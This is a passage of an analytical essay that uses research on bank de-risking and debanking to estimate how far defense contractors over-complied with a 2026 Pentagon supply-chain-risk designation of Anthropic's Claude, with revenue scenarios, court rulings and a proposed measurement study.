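Banks must identify each customer and its real owners, assess the customer's risk, and watch for suspicious transactions. Since 2012 the Financial Action Task Force has required banks to match their checks to the risk, which leaves each bank to decide how much checking is enough. De Koker and Casanovas (2024) write in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* that the task force's standards require a bank to drop a customer whose risk it cannot manage. Closing a whole class of accounts goes further than the standards require, because most classes include customers who pose little risk.

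Suppose a bank has 200 money-transfer firms as customers. Each brings in $6,000 a year and routine checks cost $4,000, so the bank earns $400,000 a year from the group. If the bank sees a one in 1,000 chance each year that one of these firms will lead to a $500 million penalty, its expected loss is $500,000 a year, more than it earns from them. Perhaps 190 of the firms are harmless. But finding out which ones would cost another $3,000 per firm, more than the $2,000 a year the bank earns from each, so it closes all 200 accounts.

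HSBC paid $1.92 billion in 2012 over Mexican drug money, and BNP Paribas's penalty for sanctions violations two years later was more than four times as large. The chance of such a penalty is much harder to estimate. De Koker and Casanovas note that banks often cite the cost of checks but rarely disclose a calculation for a particular customer, if they make one.

Small customers fare worst under this calculation. Assessors often assume that a $100 criminal transfer has the same consequences as a $100,000 one, so a firm that handles small sums can seem as risky as a large one while earning the bank much less.

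### The retreat of correspondent banks

A bank with no branch in a country can make payments there through an account at a local bank, called its correspondent. Most payments between countries pass through one or more of these accounts.

*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter 2020) uses SWIFT payment messages to count active correspondent banking relationships. The number fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The payments committee at the Bank for International Settlements has since published figures that run to 2022 (CPMI 2023).

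| Region | Fall in active correspondents, 2011–2022 |
|---|---|
| Northern America | 19% |
| Asia | 30% |
| Eastern Europe | 34% |
| Africa | 34% |
| Rest of Europe | 34% |
| Oceania | 38% |
| Rest of the Americas | 47% |

Some small island economies lost even more. The fall was 63 percent in Melanesia, a group of Pacific islands that includes Fiji, and 52 percent in the Caribbean.

These figures mix de-risking with ordinary business decisions. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial regulators, about 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because their strategy changed. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, and 22 percent cited compliance or reputation. But the survey included the cost of required checks under profitability, so it can't show how many banks ended relationships because of regulation.

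Rice and von Peter tried to separate the causes by relating each country's loss of correspondents between 2012 and 2018 to its economic growth, its trade and measures of compliance risk. Countries with stronger growth lost fewer correspondents. Countries that the task force had repeatedly labeled high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others, and perceived corruption also made the losses worse. The number of years a country had spent under US sanctions had no clear effect, and some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents.

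The 20-point gap suggests that banks responded to compliance risk as well as to weak business. The gap is an upper limit on over-compliance, because regulators wanted banks to be wary of countries with poor controls. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary, and it compares countries rather than individual banks' decisions.

### Cautious controls in South Africa

South African regulations once allowed banks to use simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, but the banks kept the fuller checks. In 2011 researchers interviewed bank compliance officers about the reasons, then refined the answers in two workshops with compliance staff and regulators. De Koker and Casanovas summarize the results as 14 causes in five groups: the law itself, non-binding standards, business considerations, the bank's own circumstances, and the conduct of supervisors.

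Several of the causes would be familiar to a contractor deciding what to do about Claude:

- Where a rule was unclear, officers designed procedures that would satisfy every reading a regulator or court might adopt.
- They planned for stricter rules that they expected later.
- Some banks applied one strict standard to the whole group because it was easier to manage.
- Senior managers turned discretionary rules into rigid ones because they doubted that staff dealing with customers would use discretion correctly.
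- Managers worried about their own penalties and careers as well as the bank's.
- Some officers thought that caution kept them on good terms with supervisors, who might then be lenient about a mistake.

Some officers had reasons other than fear to be cautious. They thought that fuller checks protected the bank against identity fraud, or gave it information it could use to sell other products. One of them said, "It is right and desirable that banks should be conservative." A contractor may likewise have security reasons for allowing only one AI vendor, and the designation may only have determined which one it dropped.

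The researchers relied on officers' accounts of their own decisions and did not measure how much each cause mattered. They also studied excessive checks, not closed accounts. De Koker and Casanovas connect the two through cost, since overdesigned checks can make a customer unprofitable. A bank that closes an unprofitable account may therefore be reacting to the cost of its own excessive checks.

### Pressure on banks in the 2010s

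In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to limit their dealings with certain industries, including payday lending. No law barred banks from serving these industries, so the operation is the closest banking parallel to a government blacklist that carries no formal ban.

The government's stated aim was to stop fraud. A fraudulent merchant needs a bank to collect money from its victims, so officials could reach many merchants by pressing a few banks. If that was the aim, a bank that dropped a lawful lender went further than the operation required.

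Critics say the pressure was meant to reach lawful businesses too. In *Newly Unsealed Documents Show Top FDIC Officials Running Operation Choke Point*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Michel (2018) blamed senior officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks. Michel described one bank that dropped a legal business after the FDIC threatened it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2025) calls the operation the most infamous case of debanking, meaning the sudden closure of a financial account. Cato wants to end the confidentiality around the system, which makes such pressure hard for outsiders to see.

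Both accounts could be true, since an operation aimed at fraud can frighten banks away from honest firms in the same industry. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues) has described the targets in both ways. The 2023 version referred to "industries prone to fraud and money laundering", and the 2024 version called them "controversial industries".

The paper offers the cleanest available test of regulatory pressure because it compares banks that the Justice Department targeted with banks that it did not, using confidential Federal Reserve records of individual loans. If lending to these industries had become less profitable, both groups should have lent less. According to a summary by the University of Rochester, where one of the researchers works, the data cover more than 5,600 affected firms. At the targeted banks, credit lines for small and medium-sized firms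 in these industries fell by about 10 percent. Targeted banks also shortened their loans and ended some relationships.

Most of the affected firms replaced all the lost credit by borrowing from banks that the operation had not targeted. Those banks' willingness to lend is good evidence that pressure rather than profit caused the cuts. It also suggests that the pressure did not spread far beyond the targeted banks. However, the loan records contain little information about closed deposit and payment accounts, and some of the lost credit may have been going to the fraudulent firms that officials were trying to stop.

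Banks kept restricting some industries after the operation ended in 2017. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed the nine largest. OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 banks required extra reviews and approvals before serving certain industries, often to protect their reputations more than their finances. The final report, in October 2026, extended the period to September 2025 and concluded that all nine had such policies (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The affected industries included oil and gas exploration, coal and firearms.

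Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told a press conference that executives' decisions had turned into bureaucracies. *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026) reports him saying that employees could cut off an industry outright or create "procedural frictions that achieved the same result". A contractor can similarly end most civilian use of Claude without announcing a ban, by requiring approval for each use.

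The OCC's findings offer much less evidence about how banks respond to government pressure. Gould attributed the restrictions on coal to fear of headlines and protests. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025) noted that the agency did not examine whether federal officials had pressed banks to limit access. President Trump had ordered the review, and experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in it and defended reputation risk as a real concern for banks.

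### What reassurance achieved

On October 23, 2014, the Financial Action Task Force told banks that its standards did not call for "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". Correspondent banks continued to withdraw, and CPMI's yearly figures show a larger fall from 2015 to 2017 than from 2012 to 2014 in every region in the table. Nobody knows how large the fall would have been without the statement, and other factors contributed, including the BNP Paribas penalty earlier in 2014.

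De Koker and Casanovas argue that continuing fines canceled out the reassurance. Supervisors also rarely asked banks to justify closing accounts. So even after the statement, a bank could pay billions in fines for keeping the wrong customer and nothing for dropping a legitimate one.

The US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after Congress ordered it to. Officials consulted more than three dozen organizations and concluded that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions. They also listed reputation, unclear expectations from regulators and the burden of complying with sanctions and other rules. The strategy recommended more consistent expectations and better incentives for banks to keep customers.

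The law firm Davis Polk, in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, said the strategy downplayed the government's part in driving banks away from risky customers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticized its explanation of the causes. The Treasury had acknowledged that the cost of compliance affects profitability, so its main finding does not rule out regulation as the underlying cause. The 200 money-transfer firms in the example were unprofitable only because of the checks and the possible penalty.

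There is no good public measure of whether the strategy worked. CPMI ended its yearly series on correspondent banking with the figures for 2022, the year before the strategy came out.

The measures of 2025 and 2026 went further than advice. In August 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told bank regulators to identify banks with policies that encourage politicized or unlawful debanking, and to remedy past cases, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*. The OCC and the FDIC then issued a joint rule, effective June 9, 2026, that bars both agencies from criticizing or acting against a bank on the basis of reputation risk, according to OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The agencies' broad definition of the term applies "regardless of how that risk is labeled".

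The OCC and the FDIC argued that reputation risk does not predict bank failures, and the Federal Reserve proposed a rule similar to theirs in February (Winthrop & Weinstine, *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). In August, the OCC and the FDIC also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026).

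The June rule binds regulators but imposes no obligations on banks (FDIC, 2026), so a bank can still drop a gun shop because it dislikes the publicity. Banks also have a separate duty to check for money laundering, and a bank that drops money-transfer firms because of those checks has little reason to take them back.

The administration has also made it riskier for banks to close accounts. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* reports that the OCC said it might refer cases to the Attorney General, and notes that banks could now suffer for having followed the same regulators' earlier requirements. This threat may influence banks more than reassurance did, because closing an account could now get them into legal trouble. But having seen this reversal, banks may also expect another under the next president and keep their old procedures ready. The rule is only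 six months old, and the OCC's review ended before it took effect, so there is no evidence yet of how banks have responded.

### Contractors compared with banks

Bank de-risking suggests that contractors will drop the least valuable uses of Claude first, even when those uses are the most clearly lawful. A human resources office that saves a few hours a month with Claude can't justify paying for a lawyer's review, but an engineering team that depends on Claude Code can. The engineers' work may end up in a defense product, while the office's almost certainly won't. A contractor that decides by the cost of review could therefore drop the safe use and keep the doubtful one. Prime contractors may treat suppliers the same way, dropping small ones that report any use of Claude and investigating only those that would be hard to replace.

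In March, government lawyers said that the Hegseth post had no legal effect. Like the task force in 2014, they told firms that the rule was narrower than feared without reducing the penalty for guessing wrong.

De-risking often hurts people whom no regulator suspected. Barclays was the last large British bank serving Dahabshiil, a firm that carries money to Somalia, and closing its account threatened the payments that Somalis in Britain were sending to their families. Sending $200 abroad cost an average of 6.5 percent, or $13, in early 2025, according to World Bank data cited by the BIS. Rice and von Peter found higher costs in countries with fewer correspondent banks, but little evidence that banks' withdrawal had raised those costs. With Claude, the firms in a similar position are small software companies whose customers demand a promise not to use it.

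However, a contractor isn't liable for Anthropic's conduct the way a bank can be for what its customers do with its accounts. The contractor only has to control its own use of Claude and tell the truth about it, which is a smaller task than detecting other people's crimes. In this respect, contractors have less reason than banks to cut everyone off.

Replacing a lost customer also differs from replacing a lost bank. A payday lender that lost one bank needed only one other, and most of the firms in the Choke Point study found enough credit elsewhere. Anthropic cannot make up for a lost customer by finding a new one, because it could have sold Claude to both. A subcontractor that loses a prime contractor over Claude can look for another, but every defense prime answers to the same department. Defense work has no close equivalent to the untargeted banks that lent to the payday lenders, though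 the civilian market does.

Finally, bank supervisors apply much of their pressure in private, and some of the evidence about Choke Point emerged only when documents were unsealed years later. Hegseth made his threat in public, and a judge blocked it within a month. Contractors could check the threat against the law much sooner than the banks could, so those that acted out of confusion had an early chance to reconsider.

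## How large is the real reach of a designation?

Earlier bans, sanctions and bank de-risking are reasons to expect over-compliance, but they don't show how large the effect is for Anthropic. A rough estimate requires knowing how much each kind of customer spends on Claude and how much of that spending ended because of the designation.

### Three groups of revenue

The method starts by dividing the vendor's yearly revenue into three groups:

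- A is covered defense work, meaning sales to the department and to contractors for their work on its contracts.
- B is everything else that those contractors buy from the vendor.
- C is what all other customers buy.

If a, b and c are the shares of each group that the vendor loses because of the designation, then

total loss = aA + bB + cC

The law requires the loss aA, and the loss bB + cC is over-compliance. The ratio of the total loss to aA is 1 if firms do only what the law requires, and 3 if the vendor loses two dollars of lawful business for each dollar of forbidden business.

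The ratio can mislead when A is tiny, as Kaspersky's government sales were, because even a small fall in other sales makes the ratio very large. It is therefore better to also report over-compliance as a share of the vendor's total revenue.

The count for Claude follows three rules. First, disputed uses, such as drafting code for a defense deliverable, go in group A, which keeps the estimate of over-compliance low. Second, sales through a cloud platform go in the final customer's group. This works because Microsoft and Google kept selling Claude. If either had stopped, Anthropic could have lost many customers who had made no decision about the designation. Third, civilian agencies are excluded because Trump's order, not the designation, threatened that business.

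Since the department was free to stop buying Claude without a designation, the designation's own effect in A is mainly on contractors.

### What Anthropic forecast in March

The main figures come from sworn statements that Anthropic's executives filed with the company's March 9 lawsuit. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Reuters' list of the figures.

| Executive | Forecast | Groups |
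|---|---|---|
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Immediate loss of more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | A |
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from work for the department alone | A |
| Ramasamy | More than $500 million a year in expected public sector revenue could shrink substantially or disappear | A and civilian agencies |
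| Rao | Loss of 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the department | A and B |
| Rao | Loss of "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue | A, B and C |

Ramasamy's two figures are annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of contracts at their current rate. Losing $150 million of that in early March would reduce 2026 revenue by about $125 million, because two months had already passed. Both figures include business that Anthropic expected but had not yet won. Its public sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and a forecast made after such a jump could easily be too high.

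The court papers use "hundreds of millions" in two ways. Rao applied it to work for the department alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* that the complaint used the phrase for the near-term risk to government and private contracts together.

Rao reached "multiple billions" by "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading". Suppose a contractor spends $10 million a year on Claude, $2 million of it on defense work, and has a 60 percent chance of taking the maximal reading. Anthropic loses all $10 million if the contractor takes that reading and only the $2 million if it reads the ban narrowly, so the expected loss is $6.8 million, of which $4.8 million comes from the $8 million of other work. The share lost in B is therefore the average chance of a maximal reading, weighted by contractors' spending.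 Anthropic has not published the chances it assigned.

These forecasts are Anthropic's own, and they assume full enforcement of all the government's measures, including the Hegseth post. Four days before the company filed them, Amodei said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. The statements are compatible because Amodei was describing the legal reach and Rao was forecasting the actual reach. But Amodei was also trying to reassure customers, and Rao had to show a judge serious harm.

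### Low, middle and high cases

The worked cases below use these round figures for one year:

- Total revenue is $20 billion. This is an assumption about how 2026 looked in early March, when Upstarts' comparison of the $200 million agreement to 1 percent of revenue implied about that rate. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the February rate lower, at roughly $14 billion.
- A is $300 million, a guess within Rao's "hundreds of millions".
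- Civilian agencies account for $200 million, which is what remains of Ramasamy's $500 million, and stay out of the calculation.
- B is $2 billion. No public source gives this number, and it is the weakest assumption. With it, the high case comes out close to Anthropic's own forecast.
- C is the remaining $17.5 billion.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A lost | 67% | 80% | 100% |
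| Share of B lost | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Share of C lost | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Loss in A | $200 million | $240 million | $300 million |
| Loss in B | $100 million | $400 million | $1,500 million |
| Loss in C | $0 | $175 million | $875 million |
| Total loss | $300 million | $815 million | $2,675 million |
| Ratio of total loss to loss in A | 1.5 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Over-compliance as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 2.9% | 11.9% |

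The low case assumes that nearly every contractor separates its defense work from the rest, as Microsoft, Google and the J2 companies said they were doing. Its figure for A is based on the department's claim in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The share of workflows moved may differ from the share of revenue lost, and the department had a motive to show that it could manage without Claude.

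In the middle case, contractors cut a fifth of their other spending. The 1 percent loss in C has some support in Anthropic's evidence. Its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, described disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, a paused $15 million contract and a $5 million cut by a financial technology company. These total about $200 million, which would be 1.1 percent of C if the designation caused all of them, none recovered and each amount was for a single year. The ratio of 3.4 is also close to the result of the Russian customs study, in which two-thirds of the lost trade had never been banned.

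The high case follows Rao. It puts the combined loss in A and B at 78 percent, within his range of 50 to 100 percent, and the total in the low billions. Contractors would have to give up three-quarters of their lawful spending on Claude, and the largest contractors' statements in the first week don't suggest that they were about to do so.

Changing B affects the results less than one might expect. If B is only $1 billion and C is correspondingly larger, the middle ratio falls to 2.6 and the high ratio to 6.6.

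The cases are very sensitive to C because it is so large. If customers with no defense work, such as banks and software companies, cut their spending by 1.7 percent because of the designation, Anthropic loses as much as it would by losing all its covered defense work.

### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew very fast after the designation. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a broker's summary of public reporting, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $17 billion for the third.

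| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | Not available | All of them, from the end of February or early March |
| Second | About $11.5 billion | About 140% | Almost entirely the Section 4713 designation alone |
| Third | About $17 billion | About 45% | Section 4713 designation alone |

If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, two and a half times the figure used in the worked cases. One percent of C would then be about $440 million instead of $175 million.

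Investors' valuation of Anthropic also rose, from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026). Part of the increase came before the designation, because a funding round early in 2026 had already valued the company at roughly $380 billion. On November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Two days later it went public at $83 a share and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

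The one alarming number in the filing, a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), has little to do with the designation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of the loss arose because the company's rising share value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors.

There is less data on customers. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, reported in June that business customers provided about 80 percent of revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. It also estimated that existing customers as a group were spending at least 40 percent more than a year earlier. That estimate is an average, so a few hundred fast-growing accounts could offset the loss of a few dozen others.

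### Why growth does not show that the loss was zero

Anthropic's loss is the difference between its actual revenue and what its revenue would have been without the designation. If it would have taken in $11.7 billion in the second quarter instead of $11.5 billion, the designation cost it $200 million, even though revenue still more than doubled. Nobody has published an estimate of what revenue would have been without the designation.

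Revenue growth also combines losses from customers who left with gains from new ones. Some customers probably came to Anthropic because it had refused the department. Amodei told his staff shortly after the post that Claude was the second most popular app in the App Store. If Anthropic gained $300 million from admirers and lost $300 million from frightened contractors, its revenue would not change, even though the contractors had over-complied by $300 million.

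A shortage of computing power may also hide departures. According to Particle News, demand was straining Anthropic's supply in the spring, and the company was renting more. A vendor that short of capacity can sell a departing contractor's share to a customer on the waiting list, so its revenue barely changes even though the contractor has cut ties. A software company with spare capacity does lose revenue, because it could have served both customers.

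Many losses would also arrive late. A customer that signed a yearly contract in January 2026 and decided in March to leave could keep paying until January 2027. The customers that asked for shorter contracts or a right to cancel were still paying in the first half of 2026.

Slower growth is equally poor evidence of harm. Mowshowitz attributed the third-quarter slowdown to some unpopular models, concerns about data retention, a strong competing model from OpenAI and possibly the summer season. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation only five days before the quarter ended, so its ruling can hardly explain the figures. A separate government action in June also distorted the comparison. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the restrictions ended. Customers that left that month may have wanted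 a supplier whose models would stay available, regardless of the designation.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google wouldn't solve the problem, because it would count customers who moved from Claude to those rivals twice.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors about the same risks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of annual revenue. At the 2026 pace, that is less than about $500 million. This figure puts an upper limit on the part of A that Anthropic sells directly, but it doesn't help estimate B because it excludes what contractors buy.

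At the February rate of $14 billion a year, the $500 million that Ramasamy expected from the public sector would have been about 3.6 percent of revenue. The drop to less than 1 percent probably comes from both lost government sales and faster growth in the rest of the business. The two figures may also differ in how they count sales through partners such as Palantir.

Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's February actions, and listed the June export restrictions beside them (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). It also said that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, give them up or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).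 Anthropic warned too that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Companies fill prospectuses with warnings because investors can sue them over risks they left out, so the presence of these warnings proves little. The wording is slightly more useful, because investors can also sue a company that describes a loss as possible when it has already happened. Anthropic wrote "may" seven months after the designation, which suggests that it had not identified a material loss by October. However, a loss has to be large to be material to a company with about $50 billion in revenue, so the losses in the low case, and perhaps the middle one, could fall below that threshold. If the high-case loss had already happened, it would be hard to describe as only possible.

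### The dispute over how contained the harm was

In April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) denied Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the company's losses against the military's interests and described Anthropic's side as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". They quoted Amodei's statement about the vast majority of customers, cited evidence that Anthropic's refusal had helped its sales, and noted that the department had not stopped contractors from using Claude in work for other customers.

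The judges found that Anthropic had documented "potentially significant" losses, especially if other agencies followed the department, and that it could not recover them even if it won. Their order does not estimate how many contractors would go further than the department required. They considered the kind of loss in worked case A and gave little attention to the kinds in B and C.

The government argued more broadly in San Francisco that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation, citing news reports from April and June about the company's growing revenue. It also argued that Anthropic didn't need a permanent injunction because its valuation had risen and its federal contracts had not yet ended.

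Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that these facts resulted from her March injunction, which had restored the earlier situation. She wrote that figures from after the injunction had "little evidentiary value" and that nothing in the record suggested the harm would still be avoided if she lifted the order. The government offered no competing forecast, so she treated Rao's as unrebutted.

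Her answer is convincing for the Hegseth post. The post was in force for only about five weeks, and growth after that cannot show what a year of it would have done. Her answer is less convincing for the Section 4713 designation, which her injunction did not cover. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while both that designation and the March memo were in force. The company may still have lost some revenue, but this growth makes it very unlikely that the designation was crippling it.

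The valuation supports the government on the same narrow point. Investors who bought shares in November knew that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation and had access to the company's warnings. They evidently expected the remaining restriction to cost little compared with Anthropic's prospects. But the middle case, a loss of $815 million, would be too small to identify from the valuation. It would be under 2 percent of 2026 revenue, and the shares rose 17 percent on their first day alone.

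The courts disagreed largely because they were judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit was judging a rule about work for the department, for which the low or middle case is the natural estimate. Lin was judging the post, Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation together, and the high case roughly forecasts their combined effect. The actual effect after early April most likely lies between the low and middle cases, given how many large contractors separated their uses, but no published figure confirms this.

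### A study that could measure the effect

A better estimate would compare defense contractors with similar firms that do no defense work. The federal government publishes its contract awards, so researchers can identify prime contractors and calculate how much of each firm's revenue comes from the department. They would then match each contractor with a firm of similar size in the same industry that spent about as much on AI before the dispute.

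The main outcome would be each firm's monthly spending on Claude. Anthropic's billing records would be the best source. Business card payment data also covers software subscriptions, but it would miss Claude bought through a cloud platform. The baseline should end in January 2026 because the first reports of a possible designation came on February 16.

In this invented example, 40 percent of the firms in both groups use Claude in January:

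| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 40% | 43% | Up 3 points |
| Matched firms with no defense work | 40% | 50% | Up 10 points |
| Estimated effect of the designation | | | Down 7 points |

Use of Claude rose among the contractors, but the designation kept 7 percent of them from using it. The revenue figures lack a comparison with what would have happened without the designation.

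The timing of the rulings offers another test. If contractors were frightened mainly by the post, the gap should open in March and narrow after the injunction took effect in early April. If the Section 4713 designation mattered more, the gap should persist and perhaps widen after September 25. A gap that grows steadily with a firm's dependence on defense revenue would suggest that firms feared losing contracts. To separate over-compliance from compliance, researchers would also need to know which accounts served defense projects, and they could learn that only from the contractors or a detailed survey.

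The number of firms limits what a study can detect. Suppose 10 percent of the comparison firms drop Claude in a year for ordinary reasons. By the usual statistical formula, researchers would need about 200 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent rate among contractors, and almost 700 in each group to detect a 15 percent rate. There might be enough customers paying over $1 million a year to detect the larger difference, but probably not the smaller one. Detecting the smaller difference would probably require including smaller accounts.

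The study would still have two flaws. Public records cover subcontractors poorly, and any subcontractor mistakenly placed in the comparison group would make the two groups look more alike and the effect look too small. The comparison firms may also have reacted to the designation. If 1 percent of them left out of fear, the study would understate losses among contractors by one percentage point and miss the loss in C. If some came to Claude out of sympathy, it would overstate losses among contractors.

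A second comparison could help with C. Foreign companies with no American government business had much less reason to fear the administration, so researchers could compare their spending with that of similar American firms outside the defense sector. The export restrictions would complicate this comparison from June on, leaving about three months of clean data. That may be enough to detect a 5 percent loss, but probably not a 1 percent loss. At the 2026 pace, even a 1 percent loss would be larger than all of A.

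## What narrows the gap between legal and actual reach?

Judge Lin's March 26 injunction removed most of the legal threat to contractors at once, leaving only the Section 4713 determination in force. If fear of the wider ban had driven firms away from Claude, many of them should have come back in April.

The injunction took effect on April 2, and the next day the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that it was restoring Anthropic's technology "to the status quo", according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The GSA again offered Claude in its chat tool and on the Multiple Award Schedule, the set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products, but the announcement doesn't show how many agencies bought it. The GSA was a defendant, and the injunction bound the government but did not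 require private firms to do anything.

On April 22, the Industry Trade Associations told the D.C. Circuit that the department was "now effectuating" the Section 4713 determination in new solicitations and existing contracts. Officials were contacting the associations' members and pressing them to restructure their products. Members that changed their defense products in response were complying with the law, though they were still unsure about the wider ban.

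### Why firms that left may stay away

A firm that has already dropped Claude has paid to switch and would have to pay again to return. If the cost of returning, spread over several years, is R a year, then under the earlier formula the firm goes back only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below (V − S − R) / L.

If switching costs $2 million, the hypothetical weapons maker leaves the blacklisted vendor when it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.8 percent. If returning costs $0.5 million, it goes back only when that chance falls below about 0.18 percent. Between those two figures, it neither leaves nor returns.

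In February, one such firm might put the chance at 1 percent and another at 0.6 percent. The first leaves and the second stays. If the injunction then lowers both estimates to 0.4 percent, neither firm reverses its decision, although they now agree about the risk. A vendor can therefore lose customers for years because of a scare that lasts a few weeks. For the same reason, if contractors' use of Claude did not recover in April, that would not prove the post had no effect on them.

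### The government's mixed signals

Officials kept sending contradictory signals about Anthropic after the designation. The source for most of the early events below is the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the source for Trump's remark is a CNBC report that the trade associations cited.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Emil Michael, the department's negotiator | Emails Amodei that "we are very close here", a day after Hegseth signed the determinations |
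| April | National Security Agency and NASA | Begin deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model, according to news reports |
| April 17 | White House officials | Hold "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about Mythos |
| April 21 | President Trump | Says Anthropic is shaping up and a deal with the department is "possible" |
| June 3 | Defense Department | Refuses to withdraw the designation |
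| June | Commerce Department | Restricts exports of two Anthropic models |
| Early September | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Says "we trust Anthropic" |
| A day later | Michael | Posts on X that Anthropic is still a supply chain risk |

Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17, the day of the White House talks, it asked the department to rescind the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. The department took almost seven weeks to refuse. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained the government should have told it sooner.

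The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, whose memo had ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems. Lin thought seeking Anthropic's help was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and the government gave her no evidence to explain the apparent inconsistency. An agency could reasonably judge a model too risky for weapons yet useful for finding flaws in its own software, but the determination did not make that distinction.

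Michael's statements matter more to a contractor than Lutnick's. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Michael said the label applied to the defense industry as well as the department. Lutnick has no say in defense contracts. The friendlier signals also concerned the government's own dealings with Anthropic, so an agency's decision to use Mythos gives no assurance to a missile maker whose accountants use Claude.

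### Two rulings and one cautious contractor

Lin's August judgment and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling went in opposite directions, but they changed little about what a contractor must do. Lin made the effects of her injunction permanent, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a determination that was already in force, so a contractor that had separated its uses in April had nothing to change after either ruling.

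After the September ruling, a contractor designing a system that will take five years to build has less reason to expect the exclusion to disappear. But the full court may rehear the case. Morse predicted a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

Lawyers' advice in the spring fits the view that the rulings left contractors roughly where they were. On April 9, Reddy, Talati and Andrews (2026) pointed to a "tension" between the two courts in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit*. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, written after the injunction, advised contractors to keep checking whether they had used Claude in defense work. It warned that an aggressive reading of Section 4713 could cover engineers who write defense software with Claude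 Code under a general license, which the government had just conceded Section 3252 did not forbid.

The law firms also differed on whether the reporting duties in FAR 52.204-30 applied. A&O Shearman, like the trade associations, treated that clause as the main one enforcing Section 4713, while Wiley noted that the government had not issued a FASCSA order against Anthropic. A contractor that received both alerts could not tell whether it was already late with a report.

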